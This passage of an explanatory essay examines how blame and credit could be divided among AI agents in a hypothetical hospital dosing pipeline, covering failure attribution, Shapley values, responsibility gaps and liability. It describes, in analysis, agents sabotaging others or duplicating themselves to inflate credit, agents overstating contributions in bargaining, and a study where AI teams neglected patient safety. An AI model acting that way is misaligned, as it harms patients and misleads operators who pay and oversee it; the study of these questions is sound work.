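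Looking for the last missed check would identify C immediately. But this method has the opposite weakness, because a vendor could supply an error-prone search model and never be found at fault as long as the operator had put a checker after it. For a pipeline like the hospital's, it makes sense to report both the origin of an error and every check that missed it.

An engineer can't tell from either rule what to fix. Suppose S1 misreads 20 doses in a year and C misses half of them, so 10 errors reach R. Halving either S1's misreadings or the share that C misses would reduce that to 5. The better repair is the cheaper one, regardless of which component acted first.

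The easiest repair may be to rewrite C's vague instruction, which is not a step in the trace because an employee of the operator wrote it before the run began. Failure attribution can only identify a component that acted during the run, so it would identify S1 or C and miss the employee. Chen and colleagues remark that many failures came from a system's design, which suggests that this problem is common.

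### Using a verdict

These tools are already useful for debugging. An engineer loses some time on a wrong suspect, but can check three plausible steps far more quickly than a hundred. In and colleagues recommend running the analysis several times and combining models from different companies. On their long traces, the best mixture of three models scored 0.50, against 0.44 for the best single model. Using several companies' models also helps the hospital, because a single investigating model might come from the same vendor as S1.

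Someone has to know that a run failed before anyone can look for the agent at fault. The bad run ended in a fluent, signed summary with no error message. Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor for such silent failures, which compares each run with earlier successful ones. At a setting that flagged 10% of good runs, it caught 63% of the failures. If 5% of all runs fail, about a quarter of the flagged runs would be real failures, and if 1% fail, about 6% would be. The monitor works best with a model's internal activations, which a hospital is unlikely to get from an outside vendor.

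Assigning blame requires much stronger evidence than debugging does. Even if Opus 5's 82.1% held up on a larger test, nearly one verdict in five would name the wrong agent. An operator that withheld payment from a vendor on that basis would often be unfair. The total over many runs is more reliable, but it can't show which agent was at fault in the run that harmed a particular patient.

The parties would also have reason to argue about which rule to use. The operator would prefer to assign fault to the earliest error, since that points to S1's vendor, while the vendor would prefer the last missed check, since that points to C, which the operator instructed, or to R. They would do better to agree on a rule in their contract, before either knows which rule will help it.

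A verdict against S1 is at least easy to check. Finding the misread figure in a long trace may be difficult, but once a tool has pointed to it, anyone can compare S1's note with the trial report. A verdict against C or R is harder to confirm. The log can show which documents they opened, but whether they should have opened the trial report depends on their job.

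## Can credit be divided by measuring each agent's effect?

Methods for finding the agent at fault start from a failed run. In the good run of the dosing example, S1 and S2 both found the key trial, D wrote up the 5 mg dose and nothing went wrong, so the hospital has credit to divide, not blame. Researchers have proposed several ways to score each agent's contribution, often to help train the agents. A hospital might want the same scores to decide which vendor to pay or which model to drop.

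### Three measures of the good run

The usual starting point is a *value function*, v, which gives a score to every possible team of agents. For the good run, suppose the planning model, C and R always take part, and a team scores 1 if the hospital gets a correct summary and 0 otherwise. At least one search model must find the trial, and D must write the summary. So v is 1 for the teams {S1, D}, {S2, D} and {S1, S2, D}, and 0 for all others.

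The simplest measure is *leave-one-out*, which compares the full team, N, with the same team minus agent i:

leave-one-out score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Without D there is no summary, so D scores 1. Without S1, S2 still finds the trial, so S1 scores 0, and S2 scores 0 for the same reason. If these scores were shares of credit, nobody would deserve any for finding the trial.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this result by considering smaller teams too. Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Coop*, explain it in terms of agents joining a team one at a time in a random order. Each agent gets whatever the score rises by when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

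φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum over all n! orders of [v(Pᵢ with i) − v(Pᵢ)]

Here n is the number of agents and Pᵢ is the set of agents that joined before i. The orders are only a way of counting, so D can join first even though it could not have written the summary before anyone had searched. Three agents can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Agent that raises the score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| S1, S2, D | D |
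| S2, S1, D | D |
| S1, D, S2 | D |
| S2, D, S1 | D |
| D, S1, S2 | S1 |
| D, S2, S1 | S2 |

D makes the difference in four of the six orders and each search model does in one, so D gets 2/3 and S1 and S2 get 1/6 each. This is the only rule that meets all four of Shapley's conditions: the shares add up to the full team's score, interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that never affects the score gets nothing, and shares from separate tasks can be added together.

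Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a third measure, the *degree of responsibility*. An agent is *pivotal* if changing what it did, and nothing else, would have changed the outcome. The measure is

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the fewest other changes needed before the agent becomes pivotal. An agent that did not cause the outcome scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six scores 1. In the good run, D is already pivotal and scores 1. S1 would be pivotal if S2 had found nothing, which is one change, so S1 scores 1/2, and so does S2.

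| Measure | D | S1 | S2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | What would the hospital lose by dropping only this agent? |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | How should the team's score be divided? |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | How close was this agent to being pivotal? |

Leave-one-out correctly shows that the hospital could have managed without S1, or without S2, but this does not imply that it could have managed without both. The degrees of responsibility add up to 2, so they cannot be used directly as shares of a payment.

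The measures also give different results for the bad run. S1, C and R could each have prevented the error, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, but the Shapley value would assign each a third of the harm. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. They use a separate measure, the degree of blame, to account for what a person knew.

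In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) later acknowledged that the definition was "naive" and suggested that 1/2ᵏ might sometimes fit our intuitions better. Each voter in the 11–0 election would then score 1/32. Halpern cites some evidence that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the original formula, though people also seem to consider how many different ways a person could have become pivotal.

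### Removing an agent changes what the others read

In the good run we could simply state which teams would have succeeded, but in a real pipeline someone has to find out, usually by removing agents and running it again. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes one procedure, in which the operator replays the original trace up to the removed agent's first turn. The remaining agents then write new messages, while a default output, such as silence, replaces the removed agent's output.

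An exact Shapley value requires a score for each of the 2ⁿ possible teams of n agents. The hospital's five models have 32 possible teams, but for the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes proof, the number of teams has more than 3,000 digits. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling some of the orders in which agents could join the team, but even 100 sampled orders of 10,000 agents could mean a million partial reruns. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

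Besides their cost, reruns can mislead because removing one agent may change how another behaves. If the operator removes S1, D receives one note instead of two. It might hedge about a dose that only one source supports, or decline to write the summary at all. The change in score would then reflect D's reaction to the missing note as well as the loss of S1's finding.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026; not the team that built TraceElephant) show in *The Trace Is the State* that more reruns cannot remove this effect. Deleting a message that later agents read word for word necessarily changes what those agents read, and averaging over more runs only measures the effect of that change more precisely. They blanked out the first agent's message in a three-agent chain working on 150 maths questions. In the 52 questions where the choice of message mattered most, the average effect on the score was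 only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but individual effects went in both directions and were typically 0.20 in size. Such errors may therefore cancel out over many runs and still badly distort the credit for a single run.

Chen and colleagues call this a bias because they want to know what a particular message was worth. A hospital deciding whether to cancel S1's contract instead wants to know how the pipeline would perform without S1, including how D would react, so removing S1 is the right test.

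### C3: replace one message and replay the rest

Chen and colleagues' own method, C3, keeps every agent in place and changes one message at a time:

1. Restore the pipeline to the moment before an agent wrote the message.
2. Have the same agent write several alternatives from the same inputs.
3. For each alternative, let the later agents finish the run several times, and average the final scores.
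4. Subtract the average score of the other alternatives.

The result is the credit for that message:

credit = average score after this message − average score after the alternatives

Suppose the operator tried this on S1's note in the bad run and got four notes, one giving 50 mg and three giving 5 mg. If every later agent passed on the figure it received, the 50 mg note would get 0 − 1 = −1. Each correct note would get 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, because two of its three alternatives were also correct.

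The replay is exact only if the trace contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool outputs, stored memories and the decisions about which agent acts when. The operator can resample a random part of the pipeline, which adds noise but no bias. If something relevant is hidden, C3 offers no guarantee. Much of what affects physician R's response is hidden, so the operator would have to stop the replay before R and score the draft against the trial report.

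Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a chain of two small models solving maths problems, where one planned and the other carried out the plan. C3 ranked alternative plans after four replays of each. Its rankings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking from 16 fresh replays, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A *critic*, a model trained to predict each message's value without replaying anything, reached only 0.29. Two separate 16-replay rankings had a correlation of 0.73, so C3 was close to the best possible result. Because the reference ranking uses the same kind of replay, the test shows only that four replays are nearly as good as 16. It does not show whether replay measures what a hospital would mean by credit.

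A team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of problems on one maths benchmark, compared with 74.5% for a team trained by giving every message in a run the same credit.

The rankings become much less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the replays in half and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so its alternative messages hardly differ in value and noise determines the ranking. By their formula, raising that chain's correlation to 0.5 would take roughly 130 replays of each message instead of four.

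C3 also cannot divide credit between S1 and D, because it compares each agent's output only with alternatives from the same agent. A search model that found the right trial every time would receive zero credit for every note, since its alternatives would be just as good. This makes sense in training, where there would be nothing to improve, but it would be a poor basis for paying a reliable vendor.

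### Tracing ideas through a single run

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid reruns altogether. Their algorithm needs only the trace of one run and a rubric that gives points for particular statements in the output:

1. Find the statements in the output that earn points.
2. Have a language model trace each one back through the run, marking every idea along the way as new, carried over from an earlier message, or derived from earlier ideas.
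3. Record which agent made each link between ideas.
4. Work out which sets of agents were enough to produce each statement, and discard any set that contains a smaller sufficient one.
5. Divide the points by the Shapley value.

In the good run, the statement that earns the point is that the dose is 5 mg. Two sets of agents were enough to produce it, {S1, D} and {S2, D}. If each agent's name stands for 1 when it takes part and 0 when it does not, the value is

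v = S1×D + S2×D − S1×S2×D

where the last term stops the full team from counting twice. The agents in each term share it equally. D gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each search model gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, the same shares as the six orders gave.

One of Jiang and colleagues' examples shows why the fourth step matters. Agent A extracts a patient's details and symptoms, and B uses them to diagnose a heart attack. B also works out that the patient, who weighs 50 kg, needs half the usual dose of an anticoagulant. Agent C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the medical record, and D writes the prescription. C gets two-thirds of the points for the diagnosis, because C could reach it alone while A and B needed each other. But C gets nothing for the prescription, because D needed A and B for the dose anyway, and they had already supplied the diagnosis.

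Jiang and colleagues compared their algorithm with an exhaustive Shapley calculation on 50 medical questions that three agents answered together. Their algorithm needed 85.7% fewer model calls because it analyzed one run, while the exhaustive method scored all seven non-empty teams. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.814 with the exhaustive ones, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for asking a model to estimate the shares. With four agents, the reduction in calls rose to 93.3%, but the correlation fell to 0.665.

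They chose a workflow in which the agents worked independently because the classical Shapley value is well defined there. This allows a clean comparison but doesn't show how accurate the method would be in the hospital's pipeline, where D's draft depends on what S1 and S2 found.

The method also relies on a model's judgment of which idea came from where, and Jiang and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct answer. They checked 160 of the links by removing the supposed source of an idea and rerunning the agent. In 149 cases the idea disappeared or became much rarer, as expected if the link was correct. When they replaced the model that does the tracing, the agents' rankings stayed similar, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, but their shares of credit varied more. The method may therefore be good enough for finding the most useful agent, but less so for dividing money.

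The check on 160 links tested whether the links the model found were real, but not whether the model had missed any. In one of the medical questions, two agents both recognised a skin infection, but the algorithm credited only the first. The rubric asked for an answer saying that the symptoms "may indicate" the infection, but the second agent had stated it as fact. A similar error about S2 in the good run would give S1 and D half the credit each and S2 none.

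### What counts as success, and who counts as an agent?

Each of these calculations depends on earlier choices. The good-run figures, for example, hold the planning model fixed. If we instead count it as a fourth agent that the summary requires, the planner and D get 5/12 each and the search models get 1/12 each. This halves the search vendors' combined share, although the run is the same.

The default output matters just as much. D gets 2/3 because we assumed there would be no summary without D. If a cheap drafting model would have written an adequate one instead, D's share would fall to zero and the search models would get half each. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing this default carefully is critical when agents have different specialities.

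The researchers who ran the drug trial get no credit under any of these choices, because they were not on the list of agents. Likewise, a calculation that included only OpenAI's agents would give Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa no credit for the Navier–Stokes proof.

Jiang and colleagues reply that a poor rubric is not a failure of the Shapley calculation. That is true, but the calculation can't settle a dispute between vendors who disagree about the rubric.

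The shares also depend on where one component ends and the next begins:

| How the components are grouped | Shapley shares |
|---|---|
| D, S1 and S2 separately | D 2/3, S1 1/6, S2 1/6 |
| S1 and S2 as one search service | D 1/2, search 1/2 |
| D as two agents, both essential | The two parts of D 5/6 in total, S1 1/12, S2 1/12 |
| D and S1 as one vendor's product | D with S1 1, S2 0 |

S2's vendor would object most to the last row, since S2 did the same work as in the first row. D's vendor could raise its share from 2/3 to 5/6 by selling its drafting model as two agents, an outliner and a writer.

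The degree of responsibility has the same weakness. Halpern imagines two voters who back the winner, one with a block of eight votes and the other with three. If nobody can split a block, the smaller voter could never have mattered and scores 0. If voters can split their blocks, the smaller voter scores 1/2, and would still score 1/2 if the blocks were one vote and a thousand. Halpern suggests measuring the share of possible changes that would make the smaller voter pivotal, which is 3/8 when the blocks are three and eight.

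Halpern regards this dependence on the model as a strength because it focuses the argument on which model describes the world better. People can often settle that question for an election by reading the rules. It is harder to settle for software, because a vendor decides how many agents to sell and can change that number after seeing the formula.

### Agents that are paid by the measure

Vendors could also try to raise their scores by changing what their agents do. Yang and colleagues argue that the Shapley value discourages this, because an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost nothing, and one that sabotages another agent reduces the total to be shared.

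Neither reply holds in the good run. S2 duplicated S1's finding and received a share of 1/6, the same as S1. Sabotage would earn even more credit. If S1 stopped S2 from finding the trial, the hospital would still get a correct summary, so the total would stay at 1. But S1 would then be essential, and its share would rise from 1/6 to 1/2.

A vendor can also gain by adding copies of its model. Suppose S1's vendor adds an identical second copy of S1. D's share rises to 3/4 and each of the three search models gets 1/12, so the vendor's total stays at 1/6 while S2's share halves. If the hospital divided a fixed search budget in proportion to the search models' shares, the vendor's part would grow from one half to two-thirds.

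Yang and colleagues also worry that an agent might dominate the work to inflate its credit. They propose dividing each agent's credit among its messages, so that a redundant message gets less than a useful one. This could help in training, but it leaves the agent's total credit unchanged, and a vendor would presumably be paid based on that total.

Hua and colleagues assume that agents are openly self-interested. In one of their games, an agent can lose 1 by pulling a lever that lets another escape and gain 10. Neither has a reason to act alone, but together they gain 9, of which the Shapley value gives each 4.5. To reach that split, the agent that escapes should pay the other 5.5. The agents estimate their own Shapley values and then bargain over the payment.

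This gives each agent a reason to overestimate its contribution, and bargaining will correct the overestimate only if the other side can detect it. The formula that Hua and colleagues give for the final settlement averages over every possible team but uses the same leave-one-out score for each, so the result is that same score. In the good run, S1 and S2 would therefore both have to claim zero.

An operator could avoid most of these problems by paying vendors a flat fee and using the scores only to decide which component to improve.

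### Small contributions with large risks

An agent may add little to an output and still be able to ruin it. Jiang and colleagues built a workflow in which several specialist agents worked in parallel and a final agent merged and formatted their answers. The final agent's Shapley share was very low because it added almost no content. But when they corrupted its instructions, the system's score dropped sharply. In a chain of five agents, corrupting almost any of them had a similar effect.

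Jiang and colleagues see this as a fault in the design of such workflows, which give great control to agents that do little of the work. In four other workflows, with a clearer division of labour, agents with larger shares also tended to do more damage when corrupted, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. The score may well be an accurate measure of the formatting agent's contribution, but an operator deciding where to put safeguards needs to measure the possible damage separately. The researchers also warn against treating contribution scores as "definitive measures of responsibility".

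Checkers score especially poorly when the calculation covers a single run. C had nothing to correct in the good run, so it would get zero on all three measures if it were added to the list of agents. Yet C might stop many wrong summaries over a year, and leave-one-out would show this if the operator applied it to all of that year's runs. Jiang and colleagues mention that their scores could be used to remove unneeded agents, but an operator who did that based on the good run could easily remove C first.

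## When does causing part of an outcome make someone responsible for it?

S1, C and R each helped to cause the wrong dose in the bad run, but that alone is not a reason to blame anyone. Blame also depends on what people could control and what they knew or should have known. In a pipeline, each party sees and controls only part of the process.

### Control, knowledge and many hands

On the standard view, described in *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), people are morally responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse people who avoided finding out or negligently failed to. Officials who say they had no choice usually had several unpleasant alternatives, so whether compulsion excuses them depends on which alternatives were realistic. For instance, R could have refused to sign, but might have lost the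 job.

These conditions are easiest to apply to one person acting alone. Thompson (1980) described the *problem of many hands* in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson preferred to judge each person's own part, arguing that the usual responses, blaming whoever is in charge or blaming everyone together, both distort responsibility.

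When many people contribute to an outcome, each can also offer the excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible. It also helps to describe the outcome precisely. An investigator could name half a dozen parties who caused "the dosing error", but asking why nobody compared the 50 mg with the trial report will soon lead to R and the employee who wrote C's vague instruction. Thompson concedes that individual faults can still add up to much less than the harm. For example, one unclear instruction and one careless signature could kill a patient.

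In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing and described three other barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. All three could appear in the bad run. S1's vendor might call the misreading a known limitation of language models and point to a disclaimer in the contract, while the operator might say that C had passed the figure.

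### Is there a responsibility gap?

In a typical many-hands case, people are at fault but it is hard to say how much. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a more radical problem, in which nobody is at fault. Normally, a machine's operator is responsible while it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do. But no manual can describe how a machine will behave if it keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap*, where nobody has enough control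 over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

The argument applies only loosely to the bad run. A language model such as S1 usually stays the same until its vendor releases a new version, so the vendor can test how often the model misreads doses. The vendor cannot predict which dose S1 will misread, but under Thompson's standard it is enough that the vendor should have known such mistakes were likely.

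Matthias also considered having a human expert check every result and take responsibility for it, but objected that if an expert were always available, nobody would need the machine. That was true of Matthias's example, a system for diagnosing lung cancer where there was no senior pathologist. But the dosing pipeline is useful even when an expert is available, because checking one figure against a trial report takes far less time than finding the trial.

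Other writers argue that there is no gap, because people choose to deploy these systems. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) bases human responsibility on the act of starting the system. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "deflationists" for those who think that existing institutions can cope, and "fatalists" for those who, like Matthias, think the gap cannot be resolved.

The deflationists are right that the operator must defend its decision to use S1. But if S1 misreads fewer doses than a human researcher would, that decision may have been right, and it would be odd to blame the operator for the 50 mg simply because it chose to use S1. The deflationists' reply also requires a human operator, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that some autonomous systems may not have one.

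*AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024) argues that the real difficulty is an abundance of responsible people. On this view, people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener's example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame but owes the parents an explanation, and it would be appalling for the driver to shrug off the death. By the same reasoning, S1's vendor, the operator and R would all owe an explanation for the wrong dose, even if each had taken every reasonable precaution.

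This closes only part of the gap. Matthias allows "responsible" to mean either that a person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs or that others can rightly resent or praise them. Kiener shows only who has to explain, so a patient's family could hear explanations from all three parties and still have nobody they can rightly resent.

### R as a moral crumple zone

People who want someone to blame may choose whoever was nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

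One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light led the operators to believe that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve had stuck open, and the operators took much of the blame. C's "pass" could have misled R in the same way. It meant that C had found no discrepancy between the figures it compared, but R could easily have taken it to mean that the dose matched the trial report.

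Whether R is a crumple zone depends on R's working conditions. Suppose R had half an hour for each summary, could open the trial report with one click and had the authority to reject anything doubtful. If R signed without looking, R was careless, and calling R a crumple zone would wrongly excuse that. Now suppose R had to sign 60 summaries a day, with no access to the sources and a manager who expected them all back by evening. R could then have done very little about the 50 mg, but might still deserve some blame for agreeing to sign summaries that nobody could check in that time. To judge R fairly, investigators therefore need to know what R could open, how long R had and whether R had ever managed to reject a summary.

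### The firing squad

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which measures how close an action was to making the difference, assumes that all the facts are known. Their *degree of blame* is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible beforehand:

degree of blame = the sum, over those situations, of [probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it]

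Suppose ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds live bullets and the rest hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each of the ten thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that he had the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

R's position can be similar. Suppose R signs 200 summaries a year without opening the sources, and expects one to contain a dangerous dose. R's degree of blame for each signature is 1/200. Over the year this adds up to 1, though 1/200 seems lenient for the signature that did the harm. It makes more sense to judge R for the habit of signing without opening the sources than for one unlucky signature.

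The result also depends on whether we use what people believed or what they should have believed. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. When a patient dies, the doctor's degree of blame is zero based on what the doctor believed. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high based on what the doctor would then have known. Similarly, R's 1/200 rises to almost 1 if R had a duty to open the trial report, but the calculation cannot establish whether R had that duty. It also leaves out a person's intentions and alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern accept are necessary for a moral judgment.

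### A formula for shares of responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, combine causation and foreseeability in a formula for dividing responsibility among the parties to a pipeline. It starts with each party's contribution:

contribution = chance of the harm in the actual run − chance of the harm with the party's decisions removed or neutralised

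The party's share is then proportional to

contribution × F

where F is 1 if a reasonably informed party in that role should have foreseen the harm, and 0 otherwise. This is an objective standard, so a party cannot escape by keeping poor records and pleading ignorance. Under a rule called *non-evasion*, any party that contributed to a foreseeable harm must get a share above zero.

The shares of responsibility may add up to less than 1. Institutions bear the remainder if they could have closed the gap, for example through certification or monitoring, and failed to. If no institution could have closed it, nobody bears the remainder, which is what Matthias calls a responsibility gap.

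In the bad run, replacing any one of S1's, C's or R's decisions with the correct one lowers the chance of the harm from 1 to 0, so each contribution is 1. For C, the correct decision is a proper check. If we compared C with having no checker at all, its contribution would be zero, because the 50 mg would have reached R anyway. If the vendor, the operator that ran C, and R should all have foreseen such an error, they get equal shares, which are a third each if there is no institutional remainder. The formula does not fix the size of that remainder, so shares of a fifth each, with two-fifths for institutions, would also satisfy every condition.

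If R had no access to the sources and so could not have foreseen the error, R's share falls to zero. The formula then allows the vendor and the operator to get half each, or to stay at a third each and leave a third to institutions.

Lack of access probably doesn't make the error unforeseeable, though, since any physician knows that dosing errors happen. R lacked the means to check for one, and the formula has no separate term for that kind of control. It also gives no share to whoever withheld the sources, unless we add that party to the list. Suppose R's employer withheld them, and R would have caught the error 60% of the time with access to the trial report. The employer's contribution is then 0.6. With R at zero and no remainder, the vendor and the operator get about 38% each and the employer gets 23%, which seems fairer than either result without the employer.

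### When two vendors make the same mistake

Suppose instead that S2 also finds the trial and reports 50 mg. If we remove either vendor's note, D copies the dose from the other's. The outcome stays the same, so both vendors have a contribution of zero. Non-evasion does not apply to them, because it covers only parties whose contribution is above zero. C and R now bear all the responsibility, although they did exactly what they did before.

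| Case, with no institutional remainder | S1's vendor | S2's vendor | Operator, for C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bad run, harm foreseeable to all | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Same run, harm not foreseeable to R | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| S1 and S2 both report 50 mg | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both report 50 mg, using degree of responsibility as the contribution | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a responsibility gap as a case where no agent could have changed the result alone. Here the gap covers only the search. Suppose two checkers had also passed the dose and two physicians had signed, and one pass and one signature were enough to release the summary. The gap would then cover the whole pipeline, and everyone's contribution would be zero.

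The vendors' defence is the old excuse that someone else would have done it. Thompson answers this by counting an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient action been present. Both notes pass that test. The test gives only a yes or no, but we can use the degree of responsibility to assign a number. S1 and S2 are each one change away from making the difference, so they score 1/2 each, while C and R still score 1. Dividing each score by the total of 3 gives the last row of the table. It is much more sensible that the two search vendors together bear a third, the same share that S1's vendor bore alone.

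The answer also depends on how a decision is "neutralised". If S1's note had given the correct 5 mg instead of disappearing, D would have had two conflicting notes, and D or C might have raised the alarm. Both vendors' contributions would then be above zero. Hu and colleagues allow either removal or neutralisation, so a vendor's lawyer would presumably argue for removal.

A vendor might also lower its score by repeating a mistake. If S1 wrote 50 mg in both its note and an attached table, correcting only one might not change the outcome. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) proposes measures under which an agent cannot reduce its own responsibility by increasing the number of its actions that would have to change.

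Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can read a party's contribution directly from a log. Their experiments test whether a monitor can predict from the early part of a run that it will fail, which is an easier task. On four benchmarks, their trained monitors did much better than chance. In one web-browsing example, the monitor associated a misdirected search query with a 51% risk of failure, and Hu and colleagues attribute the query to a developer who had not limited what the tool could retrieve. That attribution may be reasonable, but it is their own judgment, because the monitor's forecast does not estimate what would have happened if the developer had acted differently.

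### Deciding in advance who must look

All of these methods work better if people know beforehand who has a duty to do what. Thompson proposes appointing named overseers to monitor how an organisation works and change it where necessary. If they neglect this and many people together later cause a disaster, everyone will know whom to blame. The overseers should be both independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best usually depend on it. For example, the engineers who built the dosing pipeline would know its weaknesses but would have reasons not to dwell on them.

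Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, shows that reform is harder when investigators avoid naming anyone. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately did not assign individual blame. It reported that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so reformers could not tell which jobs to redesign. A hospital that concluded only that "the dose was not checked" would have the same problem.

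In the dosing pipeline, an overseer could decide what C must compare, give R access to the sources and test whether C ever rejects anything. The overseer would answer for how the hospital gets all its summaries, whereas a guarantor answers for a finished summary.

### What happened when an agent got the duty

Agents can also neglect a problem because it seems to be someone else's responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, used five Anthropic models to compare single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to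 do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

Teams generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So an operator cannot reliably predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent or a test of a team on another task.

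Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that agents who would have prevented a harm when working alone failed to prevent it in a team. Team members ran the finished program on real data less often, noticed fewer harmful results and were less likely to fix those they noticed. Some of this was because they were following instructions, since each coder had been told to build one part. An agent that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can also cause trouble.

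The researchers then tried to close the gap. On the sepsis task, neither having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, nor telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety closed it. A group chat helped some models but not others. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager both name one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and write a document setting out the safety requirements. The table shows how much safer each arrangement was than an ordinary team, averaged over the five models.

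| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 (could be chance) | +4.3 |
| Team with safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (could be chance) |
| Team with both document and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead alone therefore worked well on the sepsis task but not on the news task. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. Another Claude model labelled these behaviours from the transcripts. It had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support every label with a quotation. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so the 84% does not prove that those behaviours caused the gap.

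An agent acting as safety lead might well have caught the 50 mg dose. It would not have been answerable for missing it, because instructions that assign an agent a duty give it only a task. The operator would still be obliged to guard against wrong doses and, on Kiener's view, would still owe the patient an explanation.

The appointment could indirectly make the operator more answerable. An operator that instructs an agent to look for wrong doses has shown that it foresaw them, so it could hardly plead ignorance under Hu and colleagues' formula. Investigators would also know which instructions and permissions to examine first. But the operator could present the lead as proof of care and then blame it for the error, which would be an example of what Nissenbaum calls "blaming the computer".

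That excuse would be harder to use if the operator also named an employee to supervise the lead and gave that person the time to test it and the power to stop a run. If the lead then missed half of the wrong doses for a year, the employee would have to explain why nobody had noticed.

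## Who is legally answerable along the chain?

Naming an employee to supervise the dosing pipeline settles who must explain a wrong dose, but not who must compensate the patient. Liability law determines who pays after someone is harmed, while regulation sets duties in advance, such as keeping logs, and lets authorities fine companies that neglect them. Courts have decided few cases about chains of AI models. One of the closest cases concerns a chain of lawyers, one of whom used AI without telling the others.

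### Two law firms and nine bad citations

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, Jacquelyn Lacey sued an insurer, and the two sides disagreed about which internal documents it had to hand over. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, to handle the dispute, and in April 2025 he asked for extra briefs. The law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented Lacey. Wilner's order and the lawyers' sworn statements, on file at the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025), show how invented law got into their brief.

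| April 2025 | What happened | What the lawyers checked |
|---|---|---|
| 9th | Trent Copeland of Ellis George emails K&L Gates an outline he made with AI tools, without mentioning AI | Apparently nothing |
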